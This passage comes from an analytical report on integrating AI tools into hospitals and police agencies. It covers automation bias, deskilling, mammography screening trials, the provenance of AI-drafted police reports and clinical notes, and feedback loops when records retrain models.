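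Doctors and models also find some of the same cases hard, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctor could see it only in a randomly chosen share of them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they could not. The 17-point difference estimates the assistant's influence, but with so few doctors it could be due to chance. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations when they could see the assistant, compared with 62.3 percent when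 they could not.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answers and sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The study was not randomized, and doctors who were already unsure may have been quicker to see support in a source. Still, a hospital should be wary of assuming that citations will make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge.

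Pathologists resisted errors much better in a randomized trial of software that reads lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the software's wrong one in only 12 of them, or 10 percent of its errors and 0.2 percent of all readings. The Pakistani trial had errors in half its cases, so it measures how people respond to an error but gives little evidence of how often harm occurs in practice. Better models make errors rarer, but they may also give reviewers less reason to keep checking, and a short trial is unlikely to reveal that effect.

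### Does seniority help?

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
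| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the software's suggestions were correct. A hospital that judged its night reviewer on a month when the software did well would therefore see little reason to pay for someone more senior. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so seniority is only a partial defence. These figures probably exaggerate the problem in practice, because the software's error rate was unusually high and no patient depended on the result.

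*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* supports the same conclusion. In its small simulation with 20 radiology residents, more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), although the residents read written descriptions rather than images.

A reviewer needs more than skill. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence achieves little unless they also have enough knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A junior doctor covering several wards at three in the morning may have the opportunity but too little knowledge, authority or room to think.

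### Misses that nobody records

Suppose 100 patients with bleeds come to the hypothetical hospital each year, and the software misses 8 of them. If staff check only the scans it flags, they log 92 bleeds. A software update then doubles the misses to 16, and staff log 84. Because the number of bleeds normally varies by about 10 from year to year, staff would probably attribute the drop to a quiet year. Some of the missed patients will return in worse condition, but the doctors who treat them may not connect this with a scan the software did not flag.

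The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan is a real example. Sánchez notes that hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. Staff saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not tell from any single alert how many other patients should have had one.

Having someone read every scan, flagged or not, is safer but does not catch everything. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. If radiologists reading head scans behaved the same way, then of 8 bleeds that the software missed, they would also miss about 2 when reading unaided and about 5 when they could see that the software had flagged nothing. The study was small and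 its cases included unusually many errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Whether reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's also determines what a hospital can learn later. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 corrections and 23 harmful changes because every doctor wrote down an answer first. If a hospital stores only the final report, it can't tell whether the reviewer caught an error, missed one or introduced one. It could collect first opinions on a sample of cases from the day it starts using the software, but it can't reconstruct them afterwards.

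### A planned division of reading

Swedish breast screening offers the best evidence that software can safely take over part of mammogram reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomized trial with almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists detect cancer. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

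| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers hardly fall. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared more than two years later, and some might never have made anyone ill. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest ones, which had not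 yet spread into surrounding tissue, and this suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

The Swedish arrangement differs from the hypothetical hospital's in two ways that seem important. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software's score only determined which ones got a second reader. The researchers also counted missed cancers by following the women long enough for interval cancers to appear. The trial did not separate the effect of the reading rule from that of the detection support, or test whether the radiologists could still read as well without the software.

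It also cut the number of readings by 44 percent, as Sánchez notes. An organization that saves this much work has to decide what to do with the time. Suppose a screening programme employs ten radiologists only to read mammograms and needs the equivalent of 5.6 under the new rule. If it lets four posts lapse over the next two budgets, an administrator can still restore the old rule in a day, but the programme can't go back to two readers for every woman until it finds four more radiologists, who take years to train. A smaller department may also have fewer places for trainees.

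### Does unaided skill decline?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of unaided practice. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. The clinics used the software only on some days as part of another trial, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

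The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study cannot show that the software caused the fall, because every clinic introduced it, so there was no comparison group. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Doctors may have been more rushed or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas.

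Other figures in the study also weaken the case for lost skill. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomized trials suggest that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so either it worked unusually badly in Poland or something was lowering detection whether or not it was on. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. The women's high starting rate may have been partly luck that did not last.

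Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different reading, which their data also fit. If doctors get worse at unaided colonoscopy once they are used to AI, trials that compare AI-assisted and unaided colonoscopies in the same clinic will overstate AI's benefit.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their underlying ability and paid less attention on days without it. The study also ended while the clinics were still using AI, so it can't show whether detection would have recovered. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) addressed that question in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

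| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, after adjusting for differences between patients in the less experienced group. Any effect like the Polish one may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23 percent. They also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

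Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and the doctors who already found the most adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it "a reassuring signal". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors. Hospitals therefore have good reason to measure their doctors' unaided skill rather than assume it will fall.

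### Why people may keep delegating as quality falls

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, offers a theory of how careless review could become locked in. Hila adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies so that the quality of the results can change as more people adopt a practice:

U_A = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r·n_A

Here A is the practice of accepting AI outputs with little checking, n_A is the number of people who do this, and U_A is the payoff to each of them. P_A is the quality of their results, and C_A is the effort they spend. r is what each person gains from every other person who works the same way, as in Arthur's model. Hila argues that quality may improve at first but falls once n_A passes some threshold, because errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the outputs.

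Each additional person who delegates adds r to every delegator's payoff and subtracts the drop in quality divided by C_A. As long as r is larger than that loss, delegating becomes more attractive while the results get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a department has 20 reviewers and that C_A and r are both 0.2. Ten reviewers already delegate, quality is 0.9, and each further delegator lowers it by 0.02. When all 20 delegate, quality has fallen to 0.7, but each delegator's payoff has risen from 0.9/0.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.5 to 0.7/0.2 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.5.

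Hila treats the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone checked. The paper describes two ways to avoid this outcome. A lasting minority of people who insist on checking can keep the rest from moving to full delegation, or an institution can change the payoffs with rules, audits and penalties. A hospital can do both more easily than society as a whole, and its first choice of reviewers may determine whether it has such a minority.

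The model is not based on data, and nobody has measured r or the threshold for any group of reviewers. It also seems to describe a busy department better than a doctor working alone at night, who gains little from doing as others do except keeping up with the pace managers expect.

### A department with two stable levels of skill

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a small initial difference in skill could become a large one. Let S be a department's skill at reading scans unaided, from 0 to 1, and let P be the share of scans that its doctors read before seeing the software's output. Each year S changes by 0.3(P − S), which moves it three-tenths of the way toward P, the skill level that this much practice can sustain. If S is above 0.6, managers trust the doctors to read every scan first, so P is 1. Otherwise, managers tell the doctors to rely on the software, and P is 0.2.

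| Year | Start at 0.62 | Start at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The first department climbs toward 1 and the second sinks toward 0.2, because their small initial difference falls across the line at 0.6.

Recovering from the lower level takes two years of full practice. The first year raises S from 0.2 to 0.44, and the second raises it to 0.608, just above the 0.6 threshold. If managers stop after one year, skill sinks back toward 0.2. This is hysteresis, because restoring the conditions of the first day, when S was 0.58, would not be enough for recovery. Acting early shortens the recovery. After one year of decline, one year of full practice brings the second department back above 0.6, but after two years of decline it needs two.

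The sharp cut-off at 0.6 is an assumption. Managers are more likely to reduce unaided reading gradually as they lose confidence in their doctors. Suppose that P rises linearly from 0.2 to 1 as S rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The two stable levels remain, but departments near the dividing line separate more slowly. A department that starts at 0.62 reaches only 0.64 after a year and 0.67 after two, so its managers might not notice for some time which way it is heading.

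The two levels disappear if the slope is gentle enough. If P still equals 0.6 when S is 0.6, but a drop of 0.1 in skill reduces practice by less than 0.1, departments that start at 0.58 and 0.62 both settle at 0.6. Whether an early difference lasts in a real hospital therefore depends on how strongly the hospital cuts unaided practice when skill declines. It could roughly estimate this by comparing how many scans its stronger and weaker readers do without the software.

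### Keeping the choice reversible

The most direct way to preserve skill is to reserve some cases for doctors to read without AI, but this may harm patients. If the Swedish results held elsewhere, two radiologists reading 5,000 mammograms without AI would find about 7 fewer cancers than would be found with it. Doctors can avoid most of this harm by recording their own opinion before looking at the software's, but that takes time. Three extra minutes a scan would add up to 100 hours a year for a doctor who reads 2,000 scans.

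In the two-state model, guaranteeing a modest share of practice doesn't prevent the decline. Skill still falls to that share, and the lower level disappears only if the share is above 0.6. But a guarantee of 0.43 would cut the recovery time from two years to one, which could reasonably be enough for a hospital that mainly wants to be able to manage if a vendor withdraws the software.

Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate whether regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI could serve as a safety indicator. The audits could use old scans with known answers, which would put no patient at risk. However, doctors may try harder on a test than during an ordinary shift, so a good score may overstate how well they usually perform.

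Planted errors measure ordinary behaviour better, because reviewers don't know which cases are tests. Twenty are enough for a rough check. A reviewer who usually catches 90 percent of errors will catch at least 16 of the 20 about 19 times in 20, while one who usually catches 60 percent will do so only about once in 20. Reviewing 20 cases at five minutes each takes less than two hours. Making sure that no planted error reaches a real patient's file takes more effort. Some of the tests should also be bleeds that the software appears to have missed, or the hospital will learn only how well its staff handle the software's flags.

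Rotation would keep more people in practice, with senior radiologists taking some nights and junior doctors spending some days reading without the software. It would take up senior hours, which the hospital was already short of. The Polish study is another reason for caution. Its doctors were in effect rotating already, since the software was off on some days throughout, and their unaided detection still fell. Either the fall had little to do with skill, or alternating days did not protect their skills.

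The hospital meant its night arrangement to last only until staffing improved. But if the work seems to go well with a junior doctor and the software, managers have less reason to hire anyone, so staffing may never improve and the arrangement may never end. Setting a fixed review date at the start would take almost no effort, but someone would also need to collect the first opinions and missed bleeds to judge how well the arrangement has worked.

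## How AI outputs enter records

When the junior doctor in the hypothetical hospital accepts the software's sentence "no sign of bleeding", it goes into the patient's file. The next morning a neurologist copies it into a ward note. A discharge letter repeats it, and the family doctor adds "head scan normal" to the patient's history. Two years later another program uses that history to estimate the patient's stroke risk. Meanwhile, the vendor trains its next version on old scans and reports, including this patient's as an example of a healthy brain.

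This can happen without anyone being careless, because each person relies on what looks like a colleague's judgment. By the end, several documents seem to confirm one another, although they all originate from a single click.

Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of information, including whether a machine wrote it and who changed it. A hospital decides how much provenance to keep when it connects the software to its records, and it may do so only by accepting whatever the connection does by default. The main options are these:

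| Option | What it allows later | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the output as a draft until someone signs it | Staff can tell checked text from unchecked text | People may act on text nobody has read |
| Label machine-written text | Staff can find every affected record | A recall has to cover all records |
| Keep the original output | Auditors can compare what the software wrote with what the person signed | Machine errors look the same as human ones |
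| Log the edits | Auditors can see who changed what, and when | At best they see the total change |

A hospital can take some of these options without the others. For example, if it labels every note but overwrites every draft, it will know which notes involved AI but not what the AI contributed.

### Police reports without a first draft

Draft One, a product of the American body-camera maker Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer corrects the draft, fills in bracketed gaps, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes the text into the department's records.

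The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected emails, software settings and manuals from police agencies that used the product. EFF (2025) found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, leaving no record of which passages the software had written. If an officer generated several drafts from the same audio, nobody could compare them afterwards.

Some errors are easy to catch. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts that an AI-drafted police report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. EFF's example is more worrying. A suspect may keep saying "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and the software might write this up as agreement or even a confession, in a report that would read like any other. If the officer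 signed it, a court could not tell whether the officer had heard an agreement or had failed to correct the draft. An officer caught in a false statement could also blame the software, and the prosecution would struggle to prove otherwise.

Axon chose this design deliberately. Its product manager for generative AI told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version of a report. The comparison is partly fair, but a word-processed report has one author. EFF argues that a Draft One report has two, the company's software and the officer, and that the draft is itself a record.

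Two agencies using Draft One also ended up with very different records because only one required a disclosure in each report. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required it at the bottom of the page. When EFF asked for reports written with Draft One, staff searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a disclosure and said it could not produce a list. The information may still have existed, because Axon kept its own record of which reports used the software and exported it for a Colorado department struggling with a similar request.

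### What the laws changed

Utah acted first with a law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), that requires a disclaimer on any police record written wholly or partly by generative AI. EFF notes that the record's author must also certify that they checked it for accuracy. An auditor could tell from the disclaimer that AI was used, but would still have no draft to compare with the report.

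California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a police report written wholly or partly by AI to state this prominently and name each AI program used, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. In *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026) compare the law with broader AI statutes in Texas, Colorado and Utah, and consider it notable for addressing the reliability of police reports instead of AI governance in the abstract.

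When the governor signed the bill in October 2025, EFF pointed out that the existing version of Draft One could not comply. Police would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. Axon chose to change it, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. One large state's law was enough to alter the design within months, so it was not locked in, but the change could not recover drafts that officers had already closed.

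The new feature is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. That is reasonable, but people tend to keep defaults, and an agency in a state with no such law has little reason to look for the setting, so many departments may keep losing their drafts.

Even with the feature on, the history is incomplete. Axon saves the unedited draft but none of the versions between it and the final report. Before generating a draft, officers can type or dictate extra details, which the software works into the text. Axon doesn't store those notes, though its audit trail shows whether the officer gave any. If a saved draft contains a threat that isn't on the audio, the software may have invented it or the officer may have added it. The saved draft looks the same in both cases.

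In 2026, the ACLU also pointed out that outsiders know little about which models Axon uses, how it has adapted them, or what instructions it gives them. The California law requires the report to name the program but not the version. If an update turned out to be faulty, no one could tell from the label "Draft One" which reports it had affected.

An agency can also make Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can use the text. Like the planted errors a hospital might use to test its reviewers, these sentences check that someone has at least skimmed the draft, but an officer can delete them all and still miss a transcription error such as a misheard "yeah". Another setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can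 meet the requirement without correcting anything, and might have to change a draft that was already accurate.

Thorough checking would also use up some of the time agencies buy the product to save. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) mentions a 2024 University of South Carolina study in which Draft One had no effect on how long reports took, and a follow-up in which officers and supervisors felt that speed and quality had improved. Some prosecutors prefer not to depend on officers' checking at all. Those in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept AI-assisted narratives. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, was still writing a policy in October 2026.

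### Errors in clinical notes

AI scribes do a similar job in medicine. They listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Beyond human ears*, a review, reports that even favourable studies find invented content at rates of around 1 to 3 percent, but the studies are hard to compare because some count only false facts while others include omissions and inconsistencies.

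A low error rate per data point can still mean that many notes contain an error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used visual input as well as audio on simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or about 2 percent. If a note contained 20 such data points, each with an independent 2 percent chance of error, about a third of notes would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Many of these mistakes would be minor, but in one case the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which could hurt someone.

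Most of that scribe's errors were incorrect statements, and few were omissions. Scribes that only listen seem to err mostly by leaving things out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes omissions as the most common error in other research. An omission is harder for a doctor to notice than a strange sentence because nothing on the page points to it.

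Plausible errors are more likely to go uncorrected than silly ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. The paper also reports a draft that included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about cancer treatment. The first mistake is easy to spot, but the second looks like a cardiologist's recommendation, and a colleague might act on it.

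People write poor notes too, so AI scribes should be compared with existing practice. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* states that omissions are already particularly common in intensive-care documentation. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 emergency visits, in which notes written with an AI scribe were about as good as those written with a human scribe for adults, but worse for children. Doctors also added more text of their own when they worked with the AI. A hospital may therefore be right to adopt an AI scribe even though it makes mistakes, but it matters whether the hospital could find those mistakes later.

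Few hospitals check many of their AI-drafted notes. In the two-month pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them (4.7 percent), rating each error by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The vendor also supplied a figure for how much of the notes physicians had edited. That figure can be calculated only if the system keeps each draft until it can be compared with the signed note.

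### Copied text

Doctors were copying old text into new notes long before AI scribes arrived. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined more than 100 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Half of the text duplicated something already written about the same patient. Much of this is harmless, because some facts, such as a childhood operation, don't change. But copying carries errors forward and separates a statement from the occasion when it was first made.

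When a doctor copies a sentence from a note labeled as AI-drafted into one they type themselves, the new note may have no label, so the sentence appears to be the doctor's own.

Records systems can track text more closely. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined hospital notes in a San Francisco records system that stored the source of every character. Doctors had typed only 18 percent of the text and copied 46 percent, and the system had imported the other 36 percent from elsewhere in the record. Such a system could presumably mark machine-written text as well.

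### A recall, with and without labels

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group produces 400,000 notes a year and an AI scribe drafts 100,000 of them. Two percent of the drafts, or 2,000, contain a serious error. Doctors catch half of those before signing, so 1,000 remain in the records. The vendor then announces that the scribe has been getting drug doses wrong, and the group decides to recheck its notes.

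If the group has labelled the AI-drafted notes, it must recheck only those 100,000. At three minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Without labels, it must recheck all 400,000 notes, which takes 20,000 hours. If the labels also include the software version, and the fault affected only two months' notes, the group can start with fewer than 17,000.

Copying makes the labels less useful. Suppose doctors copy each wrong statement into the patient's next note half the time, copy that copy half the time, and so on. Each error then produces one copy on average (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), so the 1,000 original errors produce 1,000 copies. If the copies are spread evenly, about 750 are in notes that a doctor wrote without the scribe. Staff who recalled the labelled notes would miss those 750 unless they also traced each error into later notes.

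Reading a note is also a weak test of its accuracy. A reviewer can spot an impossible dose, but to catch a plausible wrong one, they need to compare the note with another source, such as the pharmacy's records or a recording of the visit.

Without the drafts, the hospital group can't tell how well either the scribe or its doctors are doing. Let e be the share of drafts with a serious error and c the share of those errors that doctors catch. The share of signed notes with an error left in them is

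e × (1 − c).

In the example this is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. A scribe that errs in 10 percent of drafts also leaves 1 percent if doctors catch nine errors in ten, as does a scribe that errs in 1 percent of drafts if doctors catch none. The group would want to replace the scribe in the first case and improve the checking in the second. Doctors also introduce errors while editing, and without the drafts those look the same as the scribe's. A hospital that overwrites its drafts therefore loses a way to measure how many of the scribe's errors its doctors catch.

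### Why lost provenance is harder to recover than a vendor

Lost provenance is irreversible in a stricter sense than vendor lock-in or hysteresis, because the information needed to restore it may no longer exist. An organization can pay to replace a vendor, as the Pentagon did, and a system with hysteresis can still return to its earlier state, though by a longer route.

A doctor might accept the software's sentence "no sign of bleeding" one night, and on another night read the scan alone and type the same words. If the hospital stores only the signed sentence, the text is identical in both cases, so no test of it can show whether the software or the doctor wrote it. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies more generally that processing a record cannot add information about where it came from.

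Other evidence can sometimes fill the gap. A vendor's logs, an old backup or a recording may show who wrote what, as when Axon produced a list that its police customer couldn't. Detection software might estimate the probability that a machine wrote a passage, but the estimate is of limited use once a person has edited the text, and it wouldn't show whether anyone checked it. The loss is strictly irreversible only when all these sources are gone. Because they tend to belong to different people with different deletion schedules, an organization may not know when that happens.

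If the hospital starts labelling its notes next month, only the older notes will be untraceable, and they will matter less as patients recover, move away or die. The gap between two hospitals that differ only in labelling also grows without amplification, by about the same number of untraceable notes each year, and in a predictable direction. Labelling is therefore a poor example of sensitive dependence, even though it may be the hardest of the four integration choices to undo.

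### When records train the next model

Records can also influence the software that later produces more of them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) showed how this could happen with software that sends police to places where they have previously recorded crime. They adapted the Pólya urn, a model in which drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely next time. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood, and each draw decides where officers go. If the officers discover a crime there, the model adds a ball of that colour.

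Suppose officers find a crime on 20 percent of visits to one neighbourhood and 10 percent of visits to the other. A fair system might send patrols in a ratio of two to one. But if the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the ratio reaches roughly ten to one by the time the urn holds about 1,100 balls. The ratio keeps growing until nearly every patrol goes to the first neighbourhood. The data seem to justify this, because police can't discover crimes in places they don't visit.

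If one neighbourhood has a higher rate, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols, whatever the urn contained at the start, so the result is less like chaos than the word "runaway" suggests. A very small difference in rates also takes effect extremely slowly. With rates of 11 and 10 percent, it would take about a trillion recorded crimes for the difference alone to produce the same ten-to-one ratio.

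Ensign and colleagues also propose making the system less likely to add a ball when officers discover a crime in a neighbourhood they were already likely to visit. If the chance of adding one equals the other neighbourhood's current share of the urn, patrols settle at the fair ratio of two to one. This requires a record of how likely the system was to send officers there, which is a kind of provenance. Using crimes that residents report also helps, because these depend less on where police go, but in the model they only weaken the feedback.

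In medicine, a successful prediction can bias the data used to train later models. If a model warns that a patient is likely to die, and staff respond and save the patient, the record shows someone with alarming test results who survived. A model trained on many such records underestimates how dangerous those results are.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used data from about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how predictions change care and, in turn, the records used to retrain models. After the first retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity. When the simulated hospital used it alongside a model for kidney injury, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent. The ranges are wide because the losses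 depend on how often staff act on a warning and how well the treatment works. Real hospitals may see smaller losses, but they can't check unless they record which patients' care a prediction affected.

Language models have since created a more direct loop, in which a model learns from text that another model wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, repeatedly trained a small language model on the previous version's output and found that its performance declined. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human-written data in each round. Developers can keep human-written data only if they can identify it, which they can't do with a hospital's notes if the hospital never recorded which ones people wrote.

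Axon is developing a milder version of this loop. Its *Detailed Description of Use Case* explains how Draft One would compare an agency's drafts with its final reports, learn the changes officers usually make, and apply them to later drafts. Draft One would keep a rule only if the same change appeared in more than 60 percent of the draft-report pairs, and would delete its temporary copies within six hours. Axon limits the rules to style and formatting, and the 60 percent requirement should keep out names and case details.

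But requiring a habit to appear in most reports doesn't exclude bad habits that most officers share. If officers in one department routinely changed "appeared to resist" to "resisted", software might treat the change as a preferred term, although it alters what the report asserts. The next officer's draft would then already contain the stronger wording. Nobody has reported this happening, and Axon plans to review the rules for quality. An outside auditor would also want to make the same comparison of drafts with final reports.

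One AI tool can pass its mistakes to another without retraining. Axon also sells Form One, which fills in names and addresses on police forms. According to Techdirt, officers in Lafayette who tested an early version complained that it got names and number plates wrong. In Axon's own records system, Draft One draws on the report's other fields, which Axon recommends filling in first. If Form One made an error in those fields and the officer missed it, Draft One could repeat it in the narrative, and the field and the narrative would appear to agree.

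### The case for deleting drafts

The best argument against keeping every draft seems to be that drafts can contain things someone removed for a good reason. A body camera may pick up a bystander talking about an illness, and a patient may mention an affair and ask the doctor to leave it out. If the police or the hospital keep the first draft, they also keep what the officer or doctor took out, and a hacker or a curious employee could read it.

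One way to store less private material is to mark which sentences the software wrote and then delete the draft. The marks would be enough for a recall, but they wouldn't show what a person deleted, so an auditor couldn't tell if an officer had cut a sentence favourable to the suspect. Restricting who can open the drafts, and deleting them with the final record, protects privacy less but lets auditors check for such cuts. Axon's settings let an agency delete drafts along with the footage behind them, but if the footage expires before the reports do, the drafts will be deleted earlier than California's law allows.

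Storage costs are a weaker objection to keeping text. A hundred thousand drafts of 5 kilobytes each take up half a gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone. Audio needs far more space, and staff must still answer requests for whatever is kept. The original version of SB 524 would have required police agencies to keep every draft and interim version. In KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), the president of the Police Officers Research Association of California, which lobbies for police unions, said this would have burdened short-staffed forces and created broad liability. Legislators narrowed the requirement to the first draft. A police spokesman in Fresno, whose department already used Draft One, didn't expect the final rules to be especially burdensome.

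Legal exposure is harder to dismiss. A defence lawyer could compare a draft with the report and present ordinary corrections as a changing story. Officers or doctors who fear this might edit less, which would make the records worse. California's law partly addresses the problem by providing that a draft is not an officer's statement. It can't remove all the risk, and probably shouldn't, because courts find false evidence through some of what Axon's manager called disclosure headaches. An agency that deletes its drafts avoids having to disclose them, but any resulting harm falls on the defendant.

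A hospital can estimate its error rate from a sample of its AI drafts. If it keeps a random 2,000 of its 100,000 drafts and checks them against recordings, it should find about 40 serious errors, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.4 and 2.6 percent. It can then compare those drafts with the signed notes to see how many errors doctors caught. But a sample isn't enough for a defendant who needs the draft of a particular report, or a patient who sues over a particular note. The hospital could keep every draft until the deadline for such claims has passed, and only the sample after that.

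## How the choices act on one another

In the hypothetical hospital, the four integration choices form a loop. The vendor decides which thresholds the hospital can set, and the threshold determines how many flags the junior doctor gets each night. With more flags, the doctor has less time for each and corrects fewer of the software's mistakes. Whatever the doctor signs goes into the records. The vendor then retrains the software on those records, and the new version produces a different set of flags.

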